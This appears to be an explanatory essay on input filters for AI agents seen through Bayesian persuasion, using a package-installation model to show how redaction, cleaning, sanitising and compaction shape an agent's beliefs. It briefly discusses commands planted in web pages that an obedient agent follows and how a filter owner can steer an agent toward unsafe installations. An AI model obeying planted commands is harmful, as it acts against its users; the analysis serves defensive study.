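# Input filters as information designers: how redaction and boilerplate removal shape what an agent believes

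## What is an input filter, and why call it an information designer?

An input filter, or filtering layer, is any step that removes or shortens material before an agent reads it. The agent can be a person, such as a judge who gets a case file after a clerk has blacked out the names. Increasingly, it is a program that uses a language model to read web pages, emails and the output of other software, and then acts, for example by buying something, sending a reply or installing a package. Whoever sets the filter's rule decides what the agent can find out. Economists study how choosing what others observe changes what they do. They call this field information design, and much of it applies to filters.

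When an agent uses a web page, one or more filters pass on part of what the page's owner published, and the agent bases its decision on that part. The same happens with an e-mail, a tool's output or a case file. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a trip, reads the airlines' pages and returns only the finished itinerary.

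Filters can sit at either end of this route. At the website's end, Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a service that the site's owner switches on. When an AI system requests a page in Markdown, a plain text format, Cloudflare converts the page and removes headers, footers and navigation. At the agent's end, Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes search tools in which the company's model, Claude, writes code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text a model can read at one time. Anthropic turned this filtering on by default. A page can pass through both filters before the agent reasons over the result.

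The main kinds of filter are redaction, boilerplate removal, sanitising and compaction.

Redaction blanks out or replaces sensitive details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, masks eight categories of them. In OpenAI's sample e-mail, it replaces both the names and the date of a product launch with placeholders.

Boilerplate removal deletes repeated or stock text that a cleaner treats as uninformative, such as menus and cookie banners. The assistant in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) drops blocks that appear word for word on more than half of an institution's pages. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or not.

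Sanitising deletes text that gives the AI agent instructions. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) presents a sanitiser designed to defend against attackers who plant commands in e-mails and web pages. It removes harmless instructions along with hostile ones.

Compaction replaces an agent's older context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that does this by default once the input passes 150,000 tokens (word fragments) and lets developers replace the standard summary prompt.

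OpenAI's redactor leaves a visible sign wherever it removes something, so its removals are marked, whereas Cloudflare's cleaner removes things silently, without leaving a sign.

### The package example

Suppose an agent must decide whether to install a software package, and 30% of packages are safe. The agent scores 1 for installing a safe package or declining an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. If it believes the package is safe with probability $p$, its expected score is $p$ for installing and $1-p$ for declining, so it installs when $p$ is at least 0.5. A package's page carries a warning exactly when the package is unsafe, but a filter between the page and the agent may remove the warning without telling the agent.

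The state is the fact that matters to the decision but is unknown to the agent, here whether the package is safe. The agent's prior is its probability for each state before it sees the filtered input (0.3 for safe), and its posterior is its probability afterwards. The filter rule is the mapping from the original material to what the agent sees. This mapping may be random, as when a redactor misses some names or a cleaner catches only some of the warnings. An informed agent knows the filter rule and uses it to update by Bayes' rule, while a naive agent treats the filtered input as if nothing had been removed.

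Write $\omega$ for the state, $x$ for the original page, $y$ for what reaches the agent, and $f(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the filter turns $x$ into $y$. The informed agent's posterior is then

$$P(\omega \mid y) = \frac{P(\omega)\sum_x P(x \mid \omega)\, f(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(\omega')\sum_x P(x \mid \omega')\, f(y \mid x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with one extra step. For a given state, the agent takes every original page that could have produced the visible text, multiplies the probability of that page by the probability that the filter would turn it into this text, and adds the products. In the standard economic model, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a single distribution links the state to the signal because one sender chooses all of it. With a filter, it helps to keep the two factors inside the sum separate, because the source controls $P(x \mid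 \omega)$ and the filter's owner controls $f$.

In the package example the rule comes down to one number. A filter that can only delete will always pass a safe page through clean, so all that remains open is the share $r$ of warnings that it removes. When the agent sees a page without a warning, the formula gives

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7r}$$

| Share of warnings removed | Informed agent's posterior for "safe" | Informed agent's decision | Naive agent's posterior for "safe" |
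|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Installs | 1.00 |
| One in seven | 0.75 | Installs | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.46 | Declines | 1.00 |
| All | 0.30 | Declines | 1.00 |

The agent sees an identical page in every row. The page supports different conclusions depending on $r$, but nothing on it indicates the value of $r$. The naive agent always installs because it reasons as though it were in the top row.

The receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model observes which rule the sender chose, but that is a lot to expect of an agent. An agent could look up the elements that Cloudflare strips, because Cloudflare publishes the list. No such list exists for Ma and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter classifier, so an agent could at best estimate how often the classifier drops the kind of text that matters to the agent.

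### A designer without a motive

Calling a filter a designer doesn't accuse anyone of bad intent. The formula includes $f$ but not the reason for choosing it, so a rule written to save money limits the agent's knowledge exactly as much as an identical rule written to deceive.

Suppose the admissions assistant's repetition rule, which deletes any sentence found on more than 50 per cent of pages, is applied to a package registry that uses one stock sentence for all its warnings. If 70 per cent of packages are unsafe, the sentence appears on 70 per cent of the pages and the cleaner deletes it everywhere. This puts the agent in the bottom row of the table, though nobody intended it. If only 40 per cent of packages were unsafe, the cleaner would leave every warning in place. The rule looks neutral, but it removes the warnings when most packages are unsafe.

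The economists' framework applies even without a real designer. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe two readings of the subject. In the literal reading, a real designer chooses what people learn to serve her own interests. In the metaphorical reading, there is no designer, and the analyst uses the same mathematics to work out what could happen under different information. They also point out that a designer need not know the state. A doctor who orders a diagnostic test doesn't know whether the patient is ill, but the choice of test still determines how much the result can reveal. Likewise, a cleaner doesn't need to know which packages are safe. Its deletions affect what an agent can learn about safety as long as the deleted text is correlated with it.

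The owner's motive does matter when the agent doesn't know the rule and has to guess it, because the owner's aims are then evidence about $f$. In Bergemann and Morris's account, the designer chooses a rule before the state is realised and then sticks to it, which economists call commitment. A cleaner's code fits that description well, since its author wrote it before the page arrived. Compaction fits less well because, although the developer fixes the prompt in advance, the model chooses what to keep after it has read everything.

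### Source, owner and user

The example that opens Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper has two parties, a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the full result. The judge starts from a 30 per cent probability of guilt and scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor scores 1 for any conviction. (The package example borrows these numbers, with "safe" in the place of "guilty" and "install" in the place of "convict".)

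A filter usually adds another party, its owner, who sets the rule for what to filter. The source writes the material, and the agent's user bears the consequences of the agent's decision. These three parties may want different things. A package's author wants installations and would prefer that the warnings be removed. The filter's owner may pay for every token the agent reads and want short pages, or may worry about leaks and want names masked. The user wants the right packages installed.

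The filter's owner varies from case to case. With Cloudflare's service, the site's owner decides whether the filter runs, so the source and the filter's owner are on the same side and the user has no say in what the conversion leaves out. In compaction, the developer who builds the agent can rewrite the summary prompt. An organisation that runs OpenAI's redactor can tune it to mask more or less. The owner's interests don't have to conflict with the user's: in Anthropic's tests on two search benchmarks, filtering raised Claude's scores by about 11 points on average and cut input tokens by 24 per cent. But a filter can score well on average and still reliably drop one kind of sentence, and the average would not show this to a user who depends on such sentences.

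### From courtrooms to AI readers

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender can often sway a rational receiver who knows that the sender picked the information to sway her, and they worked out the sender's best rule. The mathematics had forerunners, including Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games, but their 2011 paper turned it into a field. By the time Bergemann and Morris surveyed it, economists had applied it to school grades, traffic routing and the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

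Work that joins this theory to language models is recent. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) use the models as stand-ins for human receivers and distinguish signalling from framing. In signalling, which the theory has always covered, the message varies with the state and the receiver updates on it. Framing is wording that stays the same whatever the state but shifts the receiver's prior. In these terms, a summariser that drops warnings is signalling, and one that writes in a soothing tone about everything is framing. The formula above captures only the dropped warnings.

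Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, define a mecha-nudge as a change in how someone presents a choice that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for humans. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which does little for a human who is already looking at the reviews but may strongly influence a shopping agent. Prompt injection is different because it acts on the model directly and often takes options away from it. Search engine optimisation is also different because it leaves the final decision to a human. The definition depends only on outcomes, not on the source's motive, so a seller who merely copies a successful rival can produce a mecha-nudge by accident.

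Their measure is machine-usable information, in bits. It measures how much better a given family of models can predict a decision with the text than without it. Let $h_0$ be the average uncertainty about the decision that remains for the best model in the family when it sees no text, and $h_1$ the average uncertainty that remains for the best model when it sees the text. The usable information is $h_0 - h_1$. If the family contains every possible function, this is Shannon's standard measure of information. In the package example, an unfiltered page holds 0.88 bits about whether the package is safe. A filter that removes half the warnings reduces this to 0.23 bits, and one that removes them all reduces it to zero.

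Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose "select" or "pass" for each listing, then trained a second model to predict those choices with and without the listing's text. On a balanced sample, the text can supply at most 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 supplied 0.645 bits, and later listings supplied 0.143 more, or 40 per cent of the possible increase. For human readers, the change was −0.015 bits, indistinguishable from zero. Having GPT-5-mini reword the old listings added only 0.019 bits, so AI-written prose doesn't seem to explain the increase. Drug descriptions that follow a regulated template showed no shift.

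This is decent evidence that the listings changed in a way that matters to machines and hardly at all to people, but weaker evidence about why they changed. The data are observational, as Frey and Ethayarajh stress, and come from a single snapshot in November 2025, so the older listings include only those that had stayed up for three years. The measure is how predictable GPT-5-mini's choice is, so a listing that has become easier to reject scores as well as one that has become easier to select. The formal link to persuasion also does not extend to the courtroom example, where prosecutor and judge have conflicting interests, because the proof covers a case in which designer and agent are rewarded for the same thing.

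Etsy's sellers are sources, and they changed what they wrote. The measure applies equally well to a filter, since one can compute it for the text before and after any transformation. Unlike Shannon's measure, it can increase when text is deleted. Deletion never gives an ideal reasoner more information, but it can help a real model with limited attention use more information.

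## Why withhold anything from an agent?

According to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, a more informative signal never makes an agent do worse if the agent is the only decision maker, updates its beliefs correctly, and uses no resources to read. Deleting text can therefore help only if at least one of these conditions fails, and how much deletion is justified depends on which one.

### Blackwell's theorem

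The theorem compares signals by garbling. A signal $y$ is a garbling of a signal $x$ if someone who sees only $x$ could produce $y$ from it, by deleting, blurring or tossing coins, without knowing anything more about the state. A cleaner that looks at nothing but the page meets this definition automatically, because its rule $f(y \mid x)$ depends on the page and not on the state. (A filter that also checks the package against a list of known malware doesn't, because its output can carry facts that the page lacked.)

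One half of the theorem has a short proof. An agent that has the full page can run the filter itself and do whatever it would have done with the filtered page, so it can match any score that the filter allows and may do better. The other half is harder to prove. If $x$ serves every decision maker at least as well as $y$, whatever the stakes, then $y$ must be a garbling of $x$. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

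*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the resulting order is only partial. Many pairs of filters therefore can't be ranked. If one filter deletes prices and another deletes warnings, neither output is a garbling of the other. Which filter does more damage depends on whether the agent is comparing costs or checking for malware.

In the package example, an agent with the full page always decides correctly and scores 1.0. An agent with no information declines everything and scores 0.7, because 70% of packages are unsafe. If a filter removes a share $r$ of the warnings, an informed agent scores $1-0.7r$ by installing whenever it sees no warning. Once $r$ passes 3/7, it does better to decline everything, so the remaining warnings no longer affect its decision. An informed agent can thus lose at most 0.3 to the filter. A naive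 agent keeps installing whenever it sees no warning, so if the filter removes every warning it scores 0.3, compared with the 0.7 it would have scored without opening the page.

### Agents that misjudge evidence

An agent can violate the condition of correct updating by ignoring the filter, as the naive agent does, or by giving evidence the wrong weight. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other. The two states are initially equally likely, and the risky action is worth taking only when the probability of the good state is above 0.6.

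Suppose a signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 0.5625. An agent that updates correctly declines the risk in both cases and scores 0. An agent that overreacts to the favorable signal and estimates the probability at 0.625 takes the risk and loses 1.67 on average, so it would be better off without the signal.

Underreaction is milder, because an underreacting agent is never worse off with some information than with none. But more information can still be worse than less. For example, an agent might move only halfway from its prior to the correct posterior after a signal whose correct posteriors are 0, 0.625 and 0.875, each with probability one third. After the middle reading, it arrives at 0.5625 and wrongly declines the risk, so its average score is 4.58. If a filter merges the upper two readings into one, the correct posterior is 0.75, the agent arrives at 0.625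 and takes the risk, and its average score rises to 5. An agent that updates correctly also averages 5, with or without the filter.

Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the signal, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps. The result implies that some filter would help a biased agent in some decision, but the designer has to know both the bias and the decision to find that filter.

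### Text that gives orders

Whitmeyer also cites a result that a malevolent informer can always exploit an overreacting agent but never an underreacting one. That result concerns beliefs, and text can do more to a language model than change its beliefs. In Blackwell's setting, the agent is free to ignore a signal. A model that obeys a command hidden in a web page has lost that freedom, so the short proof above doesn't apply to it.

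Suppose a share $q$ of the unsafe packages' pages carry a command to install, and the agent always obeys. On unfiltered pages, the agent scores $1-0.7q$. With a sanitiser that catches every command but also deletes a share $r$ of the genuine warnings, it scores $1-0.7r$, if it still installs when it sees no warning. Sanitising then helps exactly when $r$ is smaller than $q$.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. A warning such as "do not install version 2" is an instruction, so a sanitiser that deletes harmless instructions along with hostile ones could have a high $r$. $q$ depends on the attackers, who would presumably plant more commands if nobody filtered.

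### Limited attention

Perhaps the most natural argument for filtering is that the agent can't read everything. Suppose a page has ten notices, one of which matters, and the agent reads four at random. It finds the important one 40% of the time. If a filter first cuts the page to three notices, the agent can read them all, and it misses the important one only if the filter deleted it. If the filter deletes it with probability $d$, the agent finds it with probability $1-d$, so filtering helps as long as $d$ is below 60%.

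That margin is narrower than it sounds, because a cleaner that kept three notices at random would delete the important one 70% of the time and do harm. The margin also shrinks as the agent improves. An agent that reads $k$ of $n$ notices gains only if the cleaner's error rate $d$ is below $1-k/n$. If the agent reads eight of ten notices, the error rate has to be below 20%, and if it reads all ten, any error is a loss. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old cleaner can therefore make the agent worse at finding notices.

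Whether language models resemble the agent that reads four notices in ten depends on the kind of clutter. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence containing a "secret code" in long contexts and asked five small open models for the code. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 for four of the models at up to 4,000 tokens, and for one of those four at up to 32,000. When Liu replaced that one model's filler with sentences in the same format as the hidden one, its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 tokens and more. In the shorter contexts, where Liu could separate the causes, nearly all the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item.

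Liu concludes that developers should curate the context rather than simply shorten it. The finding about neutral filler supports the second half of that advice. The finding about rival codes is harder to use because nothing in the text indicates which code is correct. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and a filter could help only if it already had the correct code.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length lowers performance even when the padding is whitespace or is hidden from the model's attention. Liu reproduced the effect of hidden padding on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. But in the code-finding task, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens and leaving it visible did not lower it at all, so the hiding itself seems to do damage. On MMLU, though, 4,096 tokens of visible whitespace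 lowered one model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

So clutter seems to do little harm when a model only has to look something up, but may do significant harm when it has to reason. Liu's models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the filler was artificial. But Anthropic measured an 11-point gain from filtering search results, which suggests that much stronger models also benefit from the removal of real clutter.

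### Attention as a choice

An agent may also decide that reading everything isn't worth the effort, even when it can. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a designer who wants the agent to decide well but doesn't bear the agent's mental effort. The designer chooses what to provide, and the agent chooses how much of it to absorb. The paper shows that full disclosure is best in every such problem if and only if there is just one issue to learn about, meaning two possible states. The agent can then learn only which state holds, so it can't attend to the wrong thing. With three or more states, the agent may focus on the wrong distinction, and the designer may be able to redirect its attention by withholding something.

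*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, illustrates this with a teacher and a student. The right answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number in that range and loses the squared distance from the right answer. Attention costs $\kappa$ times the squared distance between the student's probabilities before and after learning. The student bothers to tell two neighbouring messages apart only if

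$$|a-a'| \ge \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \nu-\nu' \rVert,$$

where $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are the beliefs that the messages produce and $a$ and $a'$ are the resulting answers.

Suppose there are three equally likely answers and $\kappa = 0.68$. If the teacher discloses everything, telling "true" from "uncertain" changes the student's answer by 1, which is less than the right-hand side, about 1.17. The student therefore sorts the questions only roughly into "probably true" and "probably false", with the uncertain ones spread over both groups. The student then answers ⅔ or −⅔ and loses 0.22 per question on average.

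If the teacher now labels one in eight of the clear questions "uncertain", the beliefs that the labels produce move closer together. The right-hand side drops just below 1, and the student attends to all three labels. The average loss falls to 0.08, and all the remaining loss comes from the mislabelled questions.

The student scores better but is worse off once the extra effort is counted. If the teacher counted that effort too, withholding information could never beat full disclosure, since the student could choose what to skip. The argument therefore suits a filter owner who wants the agent to work harder than it would by itself. An owner who filters to save tokens wants it to work less, and needs the ten-notice argument instead, in which the agent can't tell what to skip before reading it.

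The best information to withhold also depends on how attention works. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarises a model in which a well-meaning sender gives a plain recommendation in extreme cases, where the right action is clear, and full detail in intermediate ones.

A receiver's inattention can even make a self-interested sender reveal more. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models a sender who wants the same action whatever the state, and a receiver who must make an effort to see the message. In the cases Dall'Ara solves, the sender reveals the bad states but doesn't distinguish between the good ones. When seeing the message takes a little effort, the sender reveals more than when it takes none, because a receiver won't make an effort for a message that tells her little.

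### Conflicting goals and other players

Under Blackwell's theorem, information helps an agent by the agent's own measure of success. If the user measures success differently, more information may make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a booking agent might favour hotels that pay its operator a commission and otherwise pick the hotel that suits the guest. Deleting the commission field from the listings would help the guest, but only if the agent can't infer the commission from something else on the page, such as the hotel's brand.

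The theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points out that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose a seller's agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can ask for nearly everything if it knows that the buyer's agent will read the offer, but it gains nothing by making an offer it knows a filter will delete. The filter protects the buyer here because the seller knows about it.

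Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gives the classic example for markets. Everyone in a community owns 100 units of corn now and will own 200 next year in a good state or 80 in a bad one. They can trade claims to corn but can't produce or store any. If one person secretly learns next year's state, that person's expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21 through trade at the old prices, and to 10.88 through speculation. If everybody learns it, prices adjust at once, everyone ends up with the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for this public forecast.

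More public information can also reduce welfare, an argument that *Relational Communication* (2019) credits to Hirshleifer. For example, it can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 units if the year is wet and none if it is dry, while a neighbour will harvest none if it is wet and 100 if it is dry. Before anyone knows the weather, they can agree to share and be sure of 50 units each. If a reliable forecast comes out first, the farmer who expects the good harvest has no reason to agree.

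This argument supports delaying a forecast until people have insured themselves, but not withholding it permanently, because information can also improve what people produce. When the community in Hirshleifer's model can invest corn in either state's harvest, the public forecast becomes valuable because everyone can switch to the harvest that will occur.

### What an AI should disclose to fact-checkers

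Attention and biased updating have opposing effects, so experiments are needed to determine which matters more in a given case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

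The AI could disclose its probability in endlessly many ways, such as exactly, in broad bands, or only when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues avoid testing each one by estimating a function $V(x)$, the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI's probability is $x$. They assume that the AI's message affects accuracy only through $x$. Withholding detail then means merging some probabilities into their average, which is garbling again. If the AI merges 0.4 and 0.6 in equal parts, people's accuracy changes from the average of $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$ to $V(0.5)$. When $V$ is convex (bowl-shaped), merging never raises accuracy, so full disclosure is best. Withholding detail could help where $V$ is dome-shaped.

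In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. $V$ was approximately convex, and people underused the AI. When the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often by following it. At 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. These results imply a policy in which the AI decides its confident cases alone and people decide the rest with its probability fully disclosed. A second stage tested this policy against four others on new participants.

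| What people learned from the AI | Who decided the AI's confident cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact probability | AI | 74.9% |
| Only an average for all the cases passed on | AI | 74.7% |
| One of three levels | People | 72.5% |
| Its exact probability | People | 72.3% |
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |

The first-stage estimates predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%.

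Hiding the AI's view lowered performance by 3.4 points when people made every decision. As advocates of withholding fear, people put in roughly a tenth less effort when they could see the AI's probability, and less still when the AI was confident, but the lost effort didn't matter much. Performance didn't measurably fall when the probability was reduced to three levels, or when it was hidden after the AI had taken the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's underuse of the AI's view mostly to overconfidence in their own information, which hiding that view does not correct.

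Withholding information can work better in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, so much that the less precise assessments were better overall. The best policy also depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2026, would be 86.4% accurate alone and 86.7% accurate in the best mixture with people, who would still handle 13.9% of the statements.

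### Before accepting that less is better

The fact-checking study filters a single number for human readers, but its basic comparison also works for a cleaner and a language model. The same agent can do the same tasks with and without the filter. The results should then be broken down by what the filter deleted, because a good average can hide the loss of one kind of sentence. In the ten-notice example, we need to measure how often the agent finds the important notice on the full page and how often the cleaner deletes it.

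Those rates still give every mistake equal weight. If missing a security warning does a hundred times as much harm as missing a delivery notice, a cleaner that finds more notices overall can be the worse choice. The comparison also has to use the user's measure of success, not the owner's. Where attackers or trading partners will adapt to the filter, a test on past pages is a poor guide to how it will perform on future ones. The test also has to be repeated for each new model, because the better a model reads uncleaned pages, the fewer mistakes the cleaner can make and still help.

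## How far can a filter move an agent that knows its rule?

Suppose the owner of the filter in the package example earns a commission on every installation, safe or not. The agent knows about the commission and the exact share of warnings the filter removes. If the filter removes nothing, the agent installs the 30% of packages that are safe. If it removes every warning, the agent installs nothing. A rule in between makes the agent install 60% of packages, even though the agent reasons correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the same for their prosecutor and judge, and their method finds the best rule for any owner whose payoff we can write down.

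### The order of moves

The owner first chooses a filter rule, and the agent observes it. Chance then picks the state, the source's page reflects it, and the rule turns the page into filtered text. The agent reads the text, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for itself. If two actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one the owner prefers. This assumption barely affects the result here, because the owner can break the tie by removing very slightly fewer warnings, which hardly lowers the owner's payoff.

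The model also assumes commitment, meaning the owner can't change the rule or hold back its output once the page arrives. An owner who chose the deletions page by page couldn't reach 60% in this example. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that a truthful sender without commitment can match the commitment payoff only if some best outcome involves no randomness, and the best rule here randomly treats some unsafe packages differently from others. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender more than commitment does, so 60% is the most any owner can reach with an agent that reasons correctly.

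### What Bayes' rule leaves free

Write $\mu_0$ for the prior, $\mu_y$ for the agent's posterior after the text $y$, and $\tau(y)$ for the probability that the filter's output is $y$. For every filter rule,

$$\sum_y \tau(y)\,\mu_y = \mu_0.$$

For any state $\omega$, $\tau(y)\,\mu_y(\omega)$ is the probability that the text is $y$ and the state is $\omega$, so summing over all texts gives the prior probability of $\omega$. The posteriors therefore average to the prior. Economists call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible.

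Under any filter, an informed agent's average belief stays at the prior, so the filter can't make the agent more optimistic about packages in general. If some pages raise its belief, others have to lower it. The owner controls only how the posteriors spread around the prior. With a prior of 0.3, the posterior can be 0.3 on every page, or 1 on 30% of pages and 0 on the rest, or 0.5 on 60% and 0 on the rest.

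Conversely, a sender who can design any signal can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, by sending the text $y$ in state $\omega$ with probability $\mu_y(\omega)\,\tau(y)/\mu_0(\omega)$.

Spreading beliefs can benefit the filter's owner because the agent's actions change in jumps. An agent declines a package whether it thinks the probability that the package is safe is 0.3 or 0. The owner therefore loses nothing when a belief drops from 0.3 to 0, and can use that drop to offset a rise to 0.5 in other cases.

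### The envelope

We can find the best spread by plotting the owner's payoff against the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that the package is safe. The agent declines if its belief is below 0.5, so the payoff is 0. At 0.5 the payoff jumps to 1, and it stays there for all higher beliefs.

A string stretched over the top of the graph from one end to the other would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the plateau, then lie flat along it. The string traces the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never passes below the graph. The envelope's height at the prior is the most the owner can get, because each point on a straight stretch is a weighted average of the two points where the string touches the graph, and Bayes plausibility allows exactly such averages.

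In the package example, the string has a height of $2\mu$ for beliefs $\mu$ up to 0.5, so at the prior of 0.3 it is 0.6. The graph is at 0 there, so the owner gains 0.6 by using the best filter instead of hiding everything. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the string and the graph would coincide. The agent would install everything based on its prior alone, and no filter would be better for the owner than hiding all the warnings.

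An owner who wants whatever the user wants has a payoff of $1-\mu$ for beliefs below 0.5 and $\mu$ above, so the graph is a V. The string runs across the top at height 1 and touches the graph only at its ends, where the agent is certain, so this owner should pass on every warning. As with the fact-checkers' accuracy, full disclosure is best whenever the graph is bowl-shaped (convex). Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no disclosure is best whenever it is dome-shaped (concave).

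### Why three warnings in seven

The string touches the graph at beliefs 0 and 0.5, so the best rule has to produce those two posteriors. If a share $t$ of pages produces 0.5 and the rest produce 0, the average posterior is $0.5t$, which has to equal the prior of 0.3. So $t$ is 0.6, and the agent installs 60% of packages.

The two kinds of text are a page without a warning, which produces 0.5, and a page with one, which produces 0. The formula above gives the probability that an unsafe package's page arrives without a warning:

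$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.7} = \frac{3}{7}$$

For a safe package it gives $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.3 = 1$. The filter leaves safe pages unchanged and removes the warning from three in seven unsafe pages. Of every 100 packages, the agent sees 60 without a warning, 30 safe and 30 unsafe. It declines the other 40, which are all unsafe.

The agent makes the right decision on the 30 safe packages and on the 40 it declines, so it scores 0.7, the same as if it had opened no pages. The filtered pages carry information and the agent uses it correctly, but only the owner benefits.

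A cleaner that removes every warning in a certain format has the same effect as a random filter if three in seven warnings happen to have that format.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this solution hold quite generally. First, when the agent takes the action the owner likes least, it is certain that the action is right, so here it never declines a safe package. Second, when the agent does what the owner wants, it is only just willing to, since otherwise the owner could have removed a few more warnings.

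The second feature suggests a defence. Suppose a bad installation does so much harm that the agent installs only if its belief is at least $t$. To keep the belief at $t$ or higher after a page with no warning, the filter can remove at most a share $0.3(1-t)/(0.7t)$ of the warnings, and the agent installs at most $0.3/t$ of the packages.

| Belief the agent requires | Largest share of warnings removed | Share of packages installed |
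|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 in 7 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 7 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1 in 21 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 231 | 30% |

The owner can gain almost nothing from filtering if the agent is cautious and knows the rule. Caution doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the rule, because it is already certain that every page without a warning is safe.

### Filters that can hide text but not invent it

In the package example, the owner can reach the ceiling by deletion alone because the registry happens to mark unsafe packages with a warning. If the registry instead marked safe packages with a certificate, the original page would be just as informative, but deleting certificates could only make safe packages look unsafe, so the filter could no longer make an unsafe package look safe. The agent's belief that a package without a certificate is safe would never exceed 0.3, so the agent would install only certified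 packages, and the owner would do best by leaving every certificate in place. The agent would then install 30% of packages and score 1.0.

A summariser that can write as well as delete could add a certificate to three in seven unsafe pages and bring the installation rate back to 60%. A filter's influence therefore depends on whether it can write new text and, if it can't, on whether the source's text marks safe pages or unsafe ones. Certificates protect only against an owner who wants installations, because an owner who wanted to prevent installations could delete every certificate and the agent would decline everything.

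Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study this kind of restriction in general. In each state, the sender may send only messages from a given list, such as the documents that a job candidate really has. The sender can withhold messages on the list but can't forge others. If the agent scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the sender can get the desired action with a probability of at most twice the prior probability that the action is right. This is because the agent takes the action after a message only if the action is right in at least half of the cases that produce that message. For the packages, the bound is again $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The owner reaches it with warnings but gets only half of it with certificates.

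Hoefer and colleagues also ask how hard the best rule is to compute. With two states it takes a line of algebra, but real pages can differ in thousands of ways. They prove that for $n$ states, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a payoff within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best one, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, unless P = NP (unless a large class of apparently intractable problems can be solved efficiently). With a thousand states, the guarantee could be little more than a thousandth of the best payoff.

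The hard part is choosing which messages the agent should act on. Given that choice, a standard linear program quickly finds the probabilities. Suppose there is one kind of safe package and many unsafe kinds, and each unsafe kind can be made to resemble some pages but not others. Each page design that the agent is to trust must be used for some safe packages, and there are only enough of those for, say, ten designs. The owner wants the ten designs that together cover the most unsafe kinds. This is a version of a well-known hard problem on graphs. Hoefer and colleagues use it to prove that even the case with a single safe state is hard to solve exactly, though an efficient algorithm can get as close to the best solution as one likes.

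Finding the best rule becomes easy if one message, such as silence, is available in every state. This is true of a filter that may blank out any page completely, but may not be true of a cleaner that has to leave the main text alone. Even where the problem is hard, that gives the agent little protection, because the hardness applies to finding the very best rule in the worst case. An owner who tries a few hundred rules and keeps the one that sells most may do well enough.

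### Why a censor may publish the worst news

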